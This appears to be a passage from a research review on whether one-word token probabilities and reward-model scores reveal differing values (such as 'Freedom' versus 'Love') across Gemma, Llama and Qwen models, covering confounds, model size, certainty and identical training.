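Defenders of the pretraining view can reply that the measurements overstate how much later training changes a model's values, because pretrained models are bad at answering questions. Given a question about immigration, a pretrained model may continue with more questions, a news article or an argument between strangers, which the judge still has to classify as supportive, opposed or neutral. Tuning teaches the model to answer directly, which can change its score even if its values stay the same.

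The studies show signs that later training teaches a model to follow prompts, which can look like a change in values. Bhatia and colleagues had to add "Response:" to the prompt to get their pretrained models to answer. The Olmo researchers expected the pretrained version to look unsafe, because a model that only continues text will go along with a harmful request. The results of Arora and colleagues are the clearest sign. Instructing the pretrained Llama to express a value had no effect before training (1.2%, against 1.4% with no instruction). After training on a value, the same instruction raised the figure from 8.8% to 27.4%. Part of what the model had learned was to do as the prompt asked, which appears in the table as a gain in values.

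The reply is weaker against comparisons that don't start from a pretrained model. The WildChat and Alpaca versions of Llama had both learned to answer questions, so the difference in their neutrality must come from what they learned from the two datasets. Olmo first learned to answer requests during reasoning tuning, which changed its value scores less than the two stages that followed. Direct preference optimisation substantially changed the scores of a model that had already been through two rounds of supervised tuning.

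Researchers could measure the first stage more fairly by showing the pretrained model several example questions with direct answers, balanced so that they favour no value, before asking the real question. Using log-probabilities avoids part of the problem, since they can compare "Freedom" with "Love" even in a model that would rarely begin its answer with either word.

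## The view that one-word scores are a poor measure of values

Sceptics doubt that the different probabilities Gemma and Llama give to "Love" and "Freedom" have much to do with values. A word's probability also depends on how a model formats its answers, how common the word is and how the question is worded. Even a real preference for one word may not show up in a page of advice. The objections vary in strength, and at least one suggests that the reported gap is too small.

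### Formatting, fragments and tokenizers

When Christian and colleagues (2026) compared the small Gemma and Llama models, the token with the largest MWLR in either direction was a formatting mark, the double asterisk that starts bold text. It scored −0.506, slightly further from zero than "Freedom". The models would produce about that score if Gemma opened 29% of its answers with bold type and Llama 1%.

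A formatting habit can hide a value as well as be mistaken for one. When a model opens with bold type, the first-token score ignores the word that follows. Suppose Gemma opens with "Love" 40% of the time and with the bold marker 30% of the time, and writes "Love" after the marker 90% of the time. Its probability of answering "Love" is then 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.67, but the score counts only 0.40. Researchers could fix this by adding the probabilities of "Love" with and without the marker. The habit also seems more specific to one model than common to the Gemma family. In comparisons with the Gemma models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, the marker's score shrinks to −0.007 and −0.001, while "Love" and "Freedom" stay at opposite ends of the list.

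The objection about word fragments is harder to dismiss. "Un", the highest-scoring fragment on the Llama side, could begin "Unity" or "Unconditional love" but also "Universe". The scores for "Un", "Friend" and "Har" add up to 0.264 towards Llama. If all three begin words about relationships, they would offset about two thirds of the score for "Love", and the evidence that Gemma favours communion would be much weaker on this measure. We can't tell whether they do, because the score covers only the first token.

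Differences between tokenizers can also produce a score when the models' answers don't differ. If Gemma has a single token for "Friendship" but Llama splits it into "Friend" and "ship", "Friend" would score towards Llama even if both models answered "Friendship" equally often. Restricting the comparison to nouns that are single tokens in both models avoids this, but discards about half of the nouns on the list. A better solution is to score whole words by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. If Llama gives "Friend" a probability of 0.06 and "ship" a probability of 0.9 after it, "Friendship" gets 0.054.

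The tests on the ten reward models largely avoid this problem, because a reward model can score a word however many tokens it has. The split between agency and communion also appeared in those tests, so tokenizers are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Common words

A model may give a word a high score simply because the word is common. Christian and colleagues (2025) complain that tuned language models favour words that often open a response, but this applies to few of the models they listed. "The" ranked first in four of the five pretrained Gemma models but in only one of the five tuned ones, a small model from the first Gemma generation. In all three tuned Gemma 2 models, "Love" ranked first and "The" was not in the top twenty.

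Openers are therefore mainly a problem for pretrained models. Some of the pretrained models' lists also included "Pizza" and "Chocolate", which no tuned model ranked highly.

Reward models also tend to favor common words. Christian and colleagues found that more common English words received higher rewards in all ten reward models for the "best thing ever", in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Pleasant words tend to be more common than unpleasant ones, so the researchers then controlled for how positive or negative each word is. With this control, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

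This shows that rewards partly track frequency, but it does not explain why the two families differ. Frequency would have to matter more in one family than in the other. Suppose communion words are more common than agency words, and frequency influences the Llama-based models more than the Gemma-based ones when the question is about the worst thing. The Llama-based models would then rank communion words higher as answers to "worst", which is half of the pattern that Christian and colleagues (2026) found. The other half would require frequency to influence the Gemma-based models more when the question is about the greatest thing. This explanation seems contrived, but the researchers could have ruled it out by adding word frequency to their statistical model. The model they describe does not include it.

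### "Best" and "worst" are not opposites

The defence against the frequency objection relies on scores reversing between "best" and "worst" questions, so it matters what a "worst" score means. Christian and colleagues (2025) found that many tokens, such as scraps of code, were bad answers to both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", were good answers to both, so the two scores are not exact opposites.

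The reward models were also more sensitive to differences in sentiment among words that suited the question. The researchers measured how much the reward changed with each point on a word list that rates sentiment from −5 to 5. When the question used "greatest", the change was larger among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. When it used "worst", the change was larger among negative words, but in only five of the ten.

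Words like "friends" and "success" are poor answers to a question about the worst thing ever. When the Llama-based models rank communion words higher than the Gemma-based ones do for "worst", they differ in how they order answers that neither group would rank near the top. This doesn't mean that the Llama-based models rate friendship as bad. The reversal does rule out a uniform preference for certain words, but it is not a second measurement of the same value.

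The result held across 54 wordings, but these paraphrase only two questions. None asks about a good job, a good marriage or a hard decision, where someone's balance between personal goals and relationships would normally show.

### Value surveys are unstable too

Surveys cover many more subjects, but their results can change with the format of the questions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in people's answers to the same questions.

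In another experiment, the models rated pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Ratings for individualism and collectivism, the value pair closest to agency and communion, changed significantly with the number of points on the scale and with whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Requiring the model to give reasons first did not significantly change these ratings, but it had large effects on the ratings for several other values. Because the instability varies between values, researchers have to check it for each one.

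Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking of countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. This result about forced choices is the most relevant one for the one-word method.

The prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" also forces a choice. In the largest tuned Gemma 2 model, the likely first tokens included "Impossible" and "Sub", which probably begins "Subjective". A forced choice is a sensitive measure because it can expose a slight leaning that a model would not otherwise express. But that leaning may have no effect when the model can answer that it depends. Khan and colleagues warn researchers against drawing broad conclusions from one format, but they don't conclude that value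 surveys are fundamentally invalid.

### Rewards read from probabilities

Further doubts concern implicit rewards in particular. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models on the same preference pairs. Implicit reward models tend to do worse on new pairs, and the researchers traced this gap to how each type computes its reward.

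A language model converts the text so far into an internal state, a list of numbers h. For each token in the vocabulary it also has an output vector u, and the product of h and u is the token's logit. Suppose the training data contains a pair in which "Freedom" is a better answer than "Money". Training an implicit reward model on this pair raises

ln P(Freedom) − ln P(Money) = h · u(Freedom) − h · u(Money).

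The total that turns logits into probabilities cancels when two words are compared, so only those words' output vectors matter. If training doesn't change the internal state h, it moves the vector for "Freedom" towards h and the vector for "Money" away from it. The vectors for "Liberty" and "Cash" don't change, so the difference between their scores stays the same. An explicit reward model instead computes its score from the internal state after the answer. If "Liberty" produces a similar state to "Freedom", its score rises along with that of "Freedom".

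Razin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of one-token answers absent from training. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if its internal states are well organised.

Their experiments trained all the parameters and gave similar results. In one, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Both types of model learned to rank the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Learning to favour one way of agreeing had therefore lowered the reward of other ways relative to disagreement.

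The gap was smaller with realistic data. The table shows average accuracy for six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
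| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse mainly when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when models trained on chat had to judge mathematics and code, a result the theory does not explain.

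Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained both types to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of new cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit ones, but produced no correct routes.

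These results apply only partly to a comparison of Gemma with Llama. The log-ratio in that comparison doesn't have to generalise from training pairs to new ones, because it records exactly how much more probable a token is in one model than in the other. The score for "Freedom" is therefore accurate for the word, but it may not reflect the value. A model can give "Freedom" a higher probability than the other model does without doing the same for "Liberty", "Independence" or a paragraph in praise of autonomy, because the score for each of those depends partly on its own tokens.

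Some related tokens in the MWLR list score in the same direction. Lowercase "love" and two Chinese characters for love also score towards Gemma, while "Free" and "Lib", which may begin "Liberty", score towards Llama. These scores are all small, at most 0.041, but they suggest that the difference isn't confined to two English words.

The split also appears in explicit reward models, which should depend less on particular tokens, but surface features affect their scores too. Fein and colleagues found that rewards from five explicit models also depended on an answer's position and on how closely its style resembled that of particular language models. When a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

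### First tokens and written answers

The most probable first token may not match the answer a model goes on to write. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six tuned models 414 opinion questions with lettered options and compared the most probable letter with the option the model chose in its full reply. The two disagreed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many of the mismatches were refusals, and stricter instructions reduced them in most models. But including a sample question with its answer could increase the disagreement. When the sample answer was "C", the largest Llama 2 model's most probable letter was "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

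*Look at the Text* (2024) found that when the two methods disagreed, written answers were more stable under changes to the question. Both studies tested models that are now old, and the smaller models followed instructions poorly.

More recent work supports the same concern. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch et al., 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from ten newer models, using 32 million simulated responses. The models had to predict how a described person in the United States or Germany had answered. The study presented the options in four layouts and measured agreement across them with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Among the largest models, first-token probabilities scored 0.27, while a method that made the model write out one of the permitted options scored 0.74. Methods based on token probabilities also predicted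 people's answers poorly when the model was small, and the Gemma and Llama models in the main comparison have only 2 and 3 billion parameters.

The best reply is *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which uses first-token probabilities to simulate answers to the World Values Survey in 59 countries. Jian and colleagues first checked the method against written answers and found the two highly consistent. One of their prompts begins with simple arithmetic questions whose correct answers have different letters. This shows the model the format without steering it towards one option, which was the problem Wang and colleagues had found. First-token probabilities can therefore work well, but Jian and colleagues claim this only for questions with a fixed set of answers.

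The "greatest thing" question lists no options, so a model can't favour a particular option letter, and because it asks for one word, the reply has little room to change direction after the first token. For the tuned Gemma 2 models, "Love" is the most probable first token and presumably often the whole answer. Apart from the problems with formatting and fragments, the first token is probably a fair guide to a model's one-word answer, but this doesn't show whether the one-word answer is a guide to longer ones.

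### Longer answers and human rankings

Christian and colleagues (2025) made an initial search for longer responses that a reward model scores highly. No one can test every possible sequence, so they used an algorithm that starts from a string and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the reward. The short responses it found for "greatest" were again about life and love. When the researchers dropped the request for one word, responses that called the question subjective scored well for both the best and the worst thing. Many of the results were ungrammatical, and a language model would be unlikely to write them.

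Christian and colleagues (2026) call this preliminary evidence that one-token findings extend to longer text. It is weak evidence for a difference between families, because the only model they name in describing the search is the small Gemma-based reward model. A high-scoring string also shows only what a reward model would reward, which may differ from what a language model would write. The planted authority-word test gives no evidence about longer text either, because both its training and its measurement used single words.

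Christian and colleagues (2025) also compared the ten reward models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where users see two items based on Wikipedia pages, such as "Bike lane" and "Sliced bread", and choose which they rank higher. The data covered about 1.8 million comparisons by 12,515 users. The reward models scored each item as an answer to the question of which single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever.

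The average Kendall's τ between a reward model's ranking and the human one was 0.29 (range 0.22 to 0.39). Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The rankings of two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs (τ = 0.55). People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank in the reward models was 320. Five reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one Llama-based model ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

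The low correlation is a problem for anyone who treats reward models as stand-ins for human judgement. It is weaker evidence against using one-word scores to measure a model's own leanings, since an accurate measure could also show that a model differs from people. The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because users saw pictures, answered a different question and were not a representative sample. The odd first choices are a more serious problem for one-word scores because they suggest that the very top of a ranking can be close to arbitrary. This is a reason to trust the median rank of many words more than which word comes first.

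### A test on long replies

None of this evidence compares one-word scores with the values in ordinary replies from the same models. A direct test would use questions that have no one-word answer and leave room to express agency or communion, such as whether to accept a promotion abroad or stay near ageing parents. Researchers would collect many replies from each model, remove the formatting and keep the lengths similar. Human raters who don't know which model wrote each reply would score it separately for agency and communion. Counting dictionary words would take less work, but the test would be partly circular because the one-word scores rely on the same word list.

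The test needs perhaps ten models or more from several families. With only one Gemma model and one Llama model, even meaningless token scores would predict the direction of the difference half the time. The models should be tuned on similar data and be similar in size, since certainty can change with size and affect the scores. Researchers would rank the models by how far their one-word scores favour agency over communion, then by how far their long replies do. With ten models, the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and models from the same family would count for less because they are not independent. The researchers should also fix the questions and the scoring before they see any results, as Khan and colleagues recommend. If the correlation were strong, researchers could use one-word scores to screen models for their values with little computation.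 If it were near zero, the split between "Freedom" and "Love" would still be a real difference, but only in how the models answer one-word questions.

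## Whether the differences grow with model size

Christian and colleagues (2026) report that the split between "Freedom" and "Love" grows with model size, which suggests it is not a quirk of small models. They calculated MWLR between every tuned Llama 3 model from 1 to 70 billion parameters and every tuned Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion, averaging over spellings such as "Love" and "love". In all 21 pairings, "Freedom" scored higher towards Llama than "Love" did. "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens every time, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairings. For any given Llama model, the gap between the two words widened as the Gemma model got larger. With one exception, it also widened with the size of the Llama model when the Gemma model stayed the same.

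The 21 pairings are not independent, because they reuse the same three Gemma models and seven Llama models and all rely on one prompt, the "greatest thing ever" question. It is fairer to count models. If family made no difference, ranking the ten models by how strongly they favour "Freedom" over "Love" would put all seven Llama models ahead of all three Gemma models once in 120 tries. Treating each pairing as a separate coin toss would overstate the evidence, since all 21 would then agree with the prediction only about once in two million tries. One in 120 is still good evidence that the families differ on this prompt.

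The evidence for a trend with size is weaker, since three Gemma models would fall in order of size by chance one time in six. Repeating the comparison with seven Llama models adds little, because each comparison uses the same Gemma probabilities.

### One Llama model against three Gemma models

Christian and colleagues list the scores of the single tokens "Freedom" and "Love" for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 against each Gemma 2 model. The last two columns of the table, which are not in their paper, are calculated from the "Freedom" scores by assuming that Llama gives that word a probability of 0.50.

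| Gemma 2 model | MWLR, Freedom | MWLR, Love | Implied Gemma probability for Freedom | Implied Jensen-Shannon score, Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.504 | −0.386 | 0.091 | 0.185 |
| 9B | 0.830 | −0.620 | 0.021 | 0.189 |
| 27B | 1.294 | −0.644 | 0.003 | 0.178 |

The Llama model is the same in every row, so its probability q for "Freedom" is fixed. MWLR falls whenever Gemma's probability p rises, because its derivative with respect to p, ½(ln(q/p) − 1 − q/p), is always negative. "Freedom" can therefore score higher against a larger Gemma model only if that model gives it a lower probability than the smaller one does.

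The score for "Love" barely changes between the 9B and 27B models, so about 95% of the widening between them comes from "Freedom". Under the probability assumed for Llama, Gemma's probability for "Freedom" drops from about 2% to 0.3%, a change few users would notice. The bounded Jensen-Shannon score hardly changes across the series of models. Assuming 0.40 or 0.60 for Llama instead gives different probabilities, but the Jensen-Shannon score still varies by less than 15%, while MWLR rises by 157%.

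### Certainty can widen the gap by itself

Gemma's probability for "Freedom" could fall because larger Gemma models rank it lower, or because they put more probability on their top answer, "Love", which leaves less for everything else. The invented example below shows the second possibility. The more certain model's probabilities are the less certain model's, cubed and rescaled to add up to 1, which keeps the answers in the same order.

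| Answer | Llama | Gemma, less certain | Gemma, more certain | MWLR, less certain | MWLR, more certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.952 | −0.464 | −0.898 |
| Hope | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.043 | −0.126 | 0.061 |
| Beauty | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.005 | 0.093 | 0.372 |
| Freedom | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.633 | 1.729 |

The score for "Freedom" nearly triples, although both Gemma models rank the four answers identically. A test based on the median ranks of agency and communion words would show no difference between the two models. The Jensen-Shannon score for "Freedom" falls from 0.192 to 0.175.

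Part of the effect remains with a bounded score. The Jensen-Shannon score for "Love" moves from −0.200 to −0.345 because Gemma's probability for "Love" has risen a lot. The gap between the two words therefore grows from 0.39 to 0.52, compared with 1.10 to 2.63 on MWLR.

In the example, the less certain Gemma model favours "Hope" more than Llama does, and the more certain one favours it less. Something similar happens in the real lists. "Hope" and "Connection" were among the tokens most typical of Gemma when Llama was compared with the 2B model, but neither scores measurably towards Gemma in the comparisons with the two larger models. Scores towards Llama rise for several kinds of words, from 0.032 to 0.105 for "Beauty", from 0.026 to 0.047 for "Knowledge" and from 0.143 to 0.283 for the fragment "Un". "Friend" is an exception, falling from 0.061 to 0.047.

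"Connection" did not become more typical of Gemma in the larger models, as it should have if they leaned further towards communion in general. The lists look more like those of a model that puts nearly all its probability on one word. Formatting probably contributes too. The 2B model often opens with the marker for bold text and the larger ones rarely do, so some answers that count as "Love" for the larger models may have been "Love" in bold for the 2B model.

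Greater certainty could also explain the widening on the Llama side, provided that larger Llama models concentrate on some answer other than "Love".

### Whether larger models are more certain

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) shows how much certainty varies on a question with no values at stake. It calculates the probability that small open models give to each integer when asked for a random one. For numbers from 1 to 30, a distance of 0 from the uniform distribution means that all numbers are equally likely, and 0.967 means that the model always gives the same one.

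| Tuned model | Distance from uniform, smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B) | 0.964, 0.966 |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.2 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 0.645, 0.561, 0.623 |
| Qwen 3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 0.504, 0.960, 0.946, 0.924 |

The Gemma models are far more certain than the Llama ones, but certainty does not rise steadily with size in any family with more than two models. The most likely answers also look arbitrary. The 4B Gemma model answers 17 almost every time, and the 1B model answers 15 with a probability of 0.997. Between these two models, the MWLR of "17" would be at least 2.8, more than twice the highest score for "Freedom" in the series above. Two confident models, even from the same family, can therefore produce a large MWLR for an answer that reflects no value.

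Other studies find more of a trend with model size. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer continuations. Instruction tuning reduced entropy, and in the largest models it left entropy too low relative to how well the models predict human text.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write out the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 American airports. The probability of the top choice averaged 0.090 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.171 for one with 70 billion and 0.174 for one with 405 billion. Certainty therefore nearly doubled between the smallest model and the middle one, then barely rose. These figures come from probabilities the models wrote as text, not from their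 token probabilities, so they are only indirect evidence about MWLR.

### Why certainty may still matter

Even if certainty explained the whole trend, the trend would still reflect a real difference in how the models answer. In 2,000 answers, the less certain Gemma model in the invented example would produce "Freedom" about 100 times, and the more certain one about once.

Greater certainty also makes a preference harder to train away. Under the formula for a tuned model, the reward for "Freedom" must exceed the reward for "Love" by β × ln(0.62/0.05), or 2.5β, to make the two answers equally likely in the less certain model. In the more certain model, the gap must be 7.6β, three times as large. Reinforcement learning is harder still, because it can reward only responses that the model produces, and the more certain model would almost never produce "Freedom".

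Some evidence suggests that stronger preferences carry over better to longer conversations. In an Alignment Forum post, Tim ranked the values of several models with a Bradley-Terry model, using the same 43,960 queries as the Olmo study. An automated auditor then held conversations with four of the models to see which of two values each expressed more. The difference in fitted strength between "dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" was 7.10 for Grok 4 and 1.73 for GPT-4.1 mini, which means dramatic craft would win 99.9% and 85% of comparisons, respectively. The rankings predicted behaviour less well for GPT-4.1 mini, probably because its differences were smaller. The test covered only twenty pairs of values and did not compare models of different sizes within a family.

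### Evidence that larger models become more alike

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Utility Engineering* that models' preferences become more alike as the models improve. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked each model which it would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often.

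More capable models chose more decisively and more consistently. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities of different models also became more similar as capability increased, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. They ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That order reflects training methods and release dates as well as size, so the result is about capability more than the number of parameters.

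Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 newer models and made them start work on whatever they chose. On questions mostly from Quora, more capable models had fewer circular preferences (r = −0.67) and stronger preferences (r = 0.51). For work tasks, the decline in circular preferences was no longer significant once the researchers left out models that strongly favoured options in one position.

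The models agreed more on types of question than on sectors of work. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.79 for types of question but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for sectors, and a few pairs of models had almost no correlation. When the models could use software tools for anything they liked, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

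Agreement on one measure may not extend to behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, averaged over seven recent models, but using those preferences as incentives did not reliably improve the models' work. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model's ranking of countries changes with the model's deployment context.

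### How models can converge and diverge at once

Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. It uses the whole list and ignores overall scale, so it stays the same if a model becomes more certain without changing its relative preferences. MWLR is calculated for one word at a time and is very sensitive to certainty. The invented scores below, which are log-probabilities up to a constant, show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

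| Answer | Small A | Small B | Large A | Large B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Freedom | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Money | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Pain | −1.5 | −0.5 | −5 | −5 |

The cosine similarity between A and B rises from 0.22 for the small models to 0.91 for the large ones, because both large models score love and freedom far above money and pain. But the MWLR of "Freedom" from A to B also rises, from 0.41 to 0.99, because each large model scores its own top choice further above the alternatives than the small models do.

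Something similar may be happening with real models. Most of the 500 outcomes differ much more obviously in desirability than love and freedom do, so larger models may agree on the obvious cases while remaining divided on the close ones. In the survey of 106 models, Zhang and colleagues also describe large closed models as clustering more than small open ones, although their table only partly supports this. These results are consistent with the widening gap between Gemma and Llama, but they are evidence against the idea that the values of model families generally diverge as the models get larger.

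### Newer families

Studies of newer models don't show a consistent effect of size. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared different sizes of Qwen 3 (8 to 235 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion) and Mistral (12 to 123 billion). In open-ended replies, a model's size was not systematically related to how readily it endorsed limits on rights. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that the answers of larger Qwen 2.5 models matched national surveys better, with one exception among the five sizes. Model families would become more alike as they grew if they all moved towards the same survey answers, but the paper tested the effect of size only in Qwen.

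Models of different sizes in one family can also disagree considerably. In the airport study, the Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters had the same top destination for only 30% of the invented travellers. Huang and colleagues also found differences between sizes in the Qwen and Mistral families. A larger model is therefore not always a more certain version of a smaller one, and a trend across three sizes may partly reflect peculiarities of those three models.

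No one appears to have published the "Freedom" and "Love" comparison across sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 or any later family. Christian and colleagues extended their work on reward models to Qwen 2.5, but at only one size. Their largest Llama models are also much less capable than today's best models. On the capability index that Wang and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 14, while the two best models in that study scored 57. The 21 comparisons don't show whether the gap keeps widening, levels off or closes in more capable models.

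### Tests that would separate size from certainty

The simplest test needs no new models. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns using one small model from each family, and researchers could repeat this on all ten models with all 54 questions. Ranks don't change when a model only becomes more certain, so if the gap in median ranks widened with size, larger models would be ordering the words differently. Using many prompts would also guard against arbitrary favourites like the number 17.

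To compare probabilities directly, researchers could first match the models' certainty. They would raise the more certain model's probabilities to a power below 1 and rescale them, choosing the power that gives both models the same entropy. In the invented example with four answers, a power of one third turns the more certain Gemma model's probabilities back into those of the less certain one, and the apparent growth disappears. If the gap still widened after this step on both the Jensen-Shannon score and MWLR, overall certainty alone could not explain it.

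These tests would still not show whether size caused the change, because developers may train the sizes of one family on different amounts of text and tune them differently. To find out, researchers would need two families, each trained at several sizes on its own fixed body of text, and would have to tune every model the same way. The Pythia family could be a starting point. Cao and colleagues studied it at five sizes between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, and it is the only one of their four families whose training details are public. With five sizes per family, a steadily widening gap would arise by chance once in 120 tries, compared with once in six for the three Gemma models.

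## Whether identical training removes the differences

To control for differences in preference data and training methods, Christian and colleagues (2026) trained their own reward models from both families with the same data and settings. The gap between the families narrowed during training, but whether it closed depended on the amount of data and which families they compared.

### Reward models trained on the same preferences

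The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They trained each model on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, going through the data twice in batches of 16, which took 9,578 steps. They saved a copy every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the "greatest thing ever" question.

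At the first checkpoint, the Llama-based model ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based model did. The gap narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. It may have started wider than it was at the first checkpoint, because each model had already trained on 16,000 pairs by then. Earlier measurements would mean little, since the layer that produces the score usually starts with random weights.

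The two models' word rankings grew more similar between the first and last checkpoints. The Gemma-based model came to rank agency words such as "choice" higher and communion words such as "neighbors", "teachers" and "volunteers" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "compromises", "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. Which words moved most depends partly on where they started, because a word already near the top has little room to rise. The narrowing gap between whole categories is therefore better evidence of convergence.

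Taken alone, the highest-scoring tokens suggest instead that Llama was the family that favoured love. At the end of training, the top five for the Llama-based model were "groot" (Dutch for "great"), "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma-based model's top five were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder", followed by "Possibility".

The Bradley-Terry penalty could explain why the gap stopped narrowing. The effect of a training pair on the model depends on one minus the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, which is 0.5 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.18 when the chosen response leads by 1.5 and 0.018 when it leads by 4. Once a model confidently orders most of its training pairs, further training changes little, including rankings that the pairs don't cover. Much of the ranking had settled by step 4,000, when its Kendall's τ with the final ranking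 was about 0.75 for the Llama-based model and 0.85 for the Gemma-based one. Ignoring ties, about 87% and 92% of token pairs were already in their final order.

### More preference data

To test whether more data would close the gap, Christian and colleagues trained further models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000. The gap shrank with more data, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice between Skywork and Unified Feedback made little difference.

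These runs don't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. Every model went through its data twice, so runs with more data were also longer, ranging from about 1,600 steps to about 13,000. The Skywork run suggests that variety matters more than length, because most of its plateau fell in the second pass, when every pair was a repeat. A direct test would train on 13,000 pairs, repeated for 13,000 steps.

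The researchers also describe only one run for each setting, with fixed random seeds, so we don't know how much the final gap varies by chance. Itzhak and colleagues, who repeated their runs, found that cognitive biases varied slightly more between seeds than abilities such as factual knowledge did. A difference between the runs with 53,000 and 106,000 pairs could be partly due to chance, although a steady trend across four sizes is less likely to be.

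### Qwen and the models of Yang and colleagues

In an exploratory extension, Christian and colleagues trained a reward model built on Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 in the same way. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based model. This preference did not weaken over the Skywork run and may have grown slightly. After training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, the model still differed from both the Llama-based and the Gemma-based models.

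Gemma and Llama approached each other from opposite sides, as they would if preference data pulled every model towards the same values. Qwen stayed where it was, which counts against that simple account.

The third result comes from reward models that other researchers had trained on much more data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, wanted reward models that judge unfamiliar responses better. They argue that a new scoring layer with random weights can distort what the language model has learned. Their method therefore keeps the part of the model that predicts tokens and trains it alongside the scoring layer, using

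total penalty = (1 − α) × preference penalty + α × text-generation penalty.

The number α sets the weight given to text generation. In the version that worked best, the second penalty falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. Both parts of the model use the same internal states, so those states have to remain useful for generating text.

The reward model was less accurate when training left the original states entirely unchanged. With a small Gemma model and 400,000 training pairs, training only the scoring layer gave 63.8% accuracy on new pairs from the same source, compared with 72.1% for standard training and 73.2% for the method of Yang and colleagues. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three methods scored 66.4%, 73.4% and 79.8%.

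Christian and colleagues measured a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model that Yang and colleagues had trained first with this method on 632,000 pairs and then on Skywork without the text-generation penalty. The gap between agency and communion was still striking. A large difference in the models' overall performance does not explain it, since a model card on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists RewardBench scores of 88.4 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma version and 90.9 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama version.

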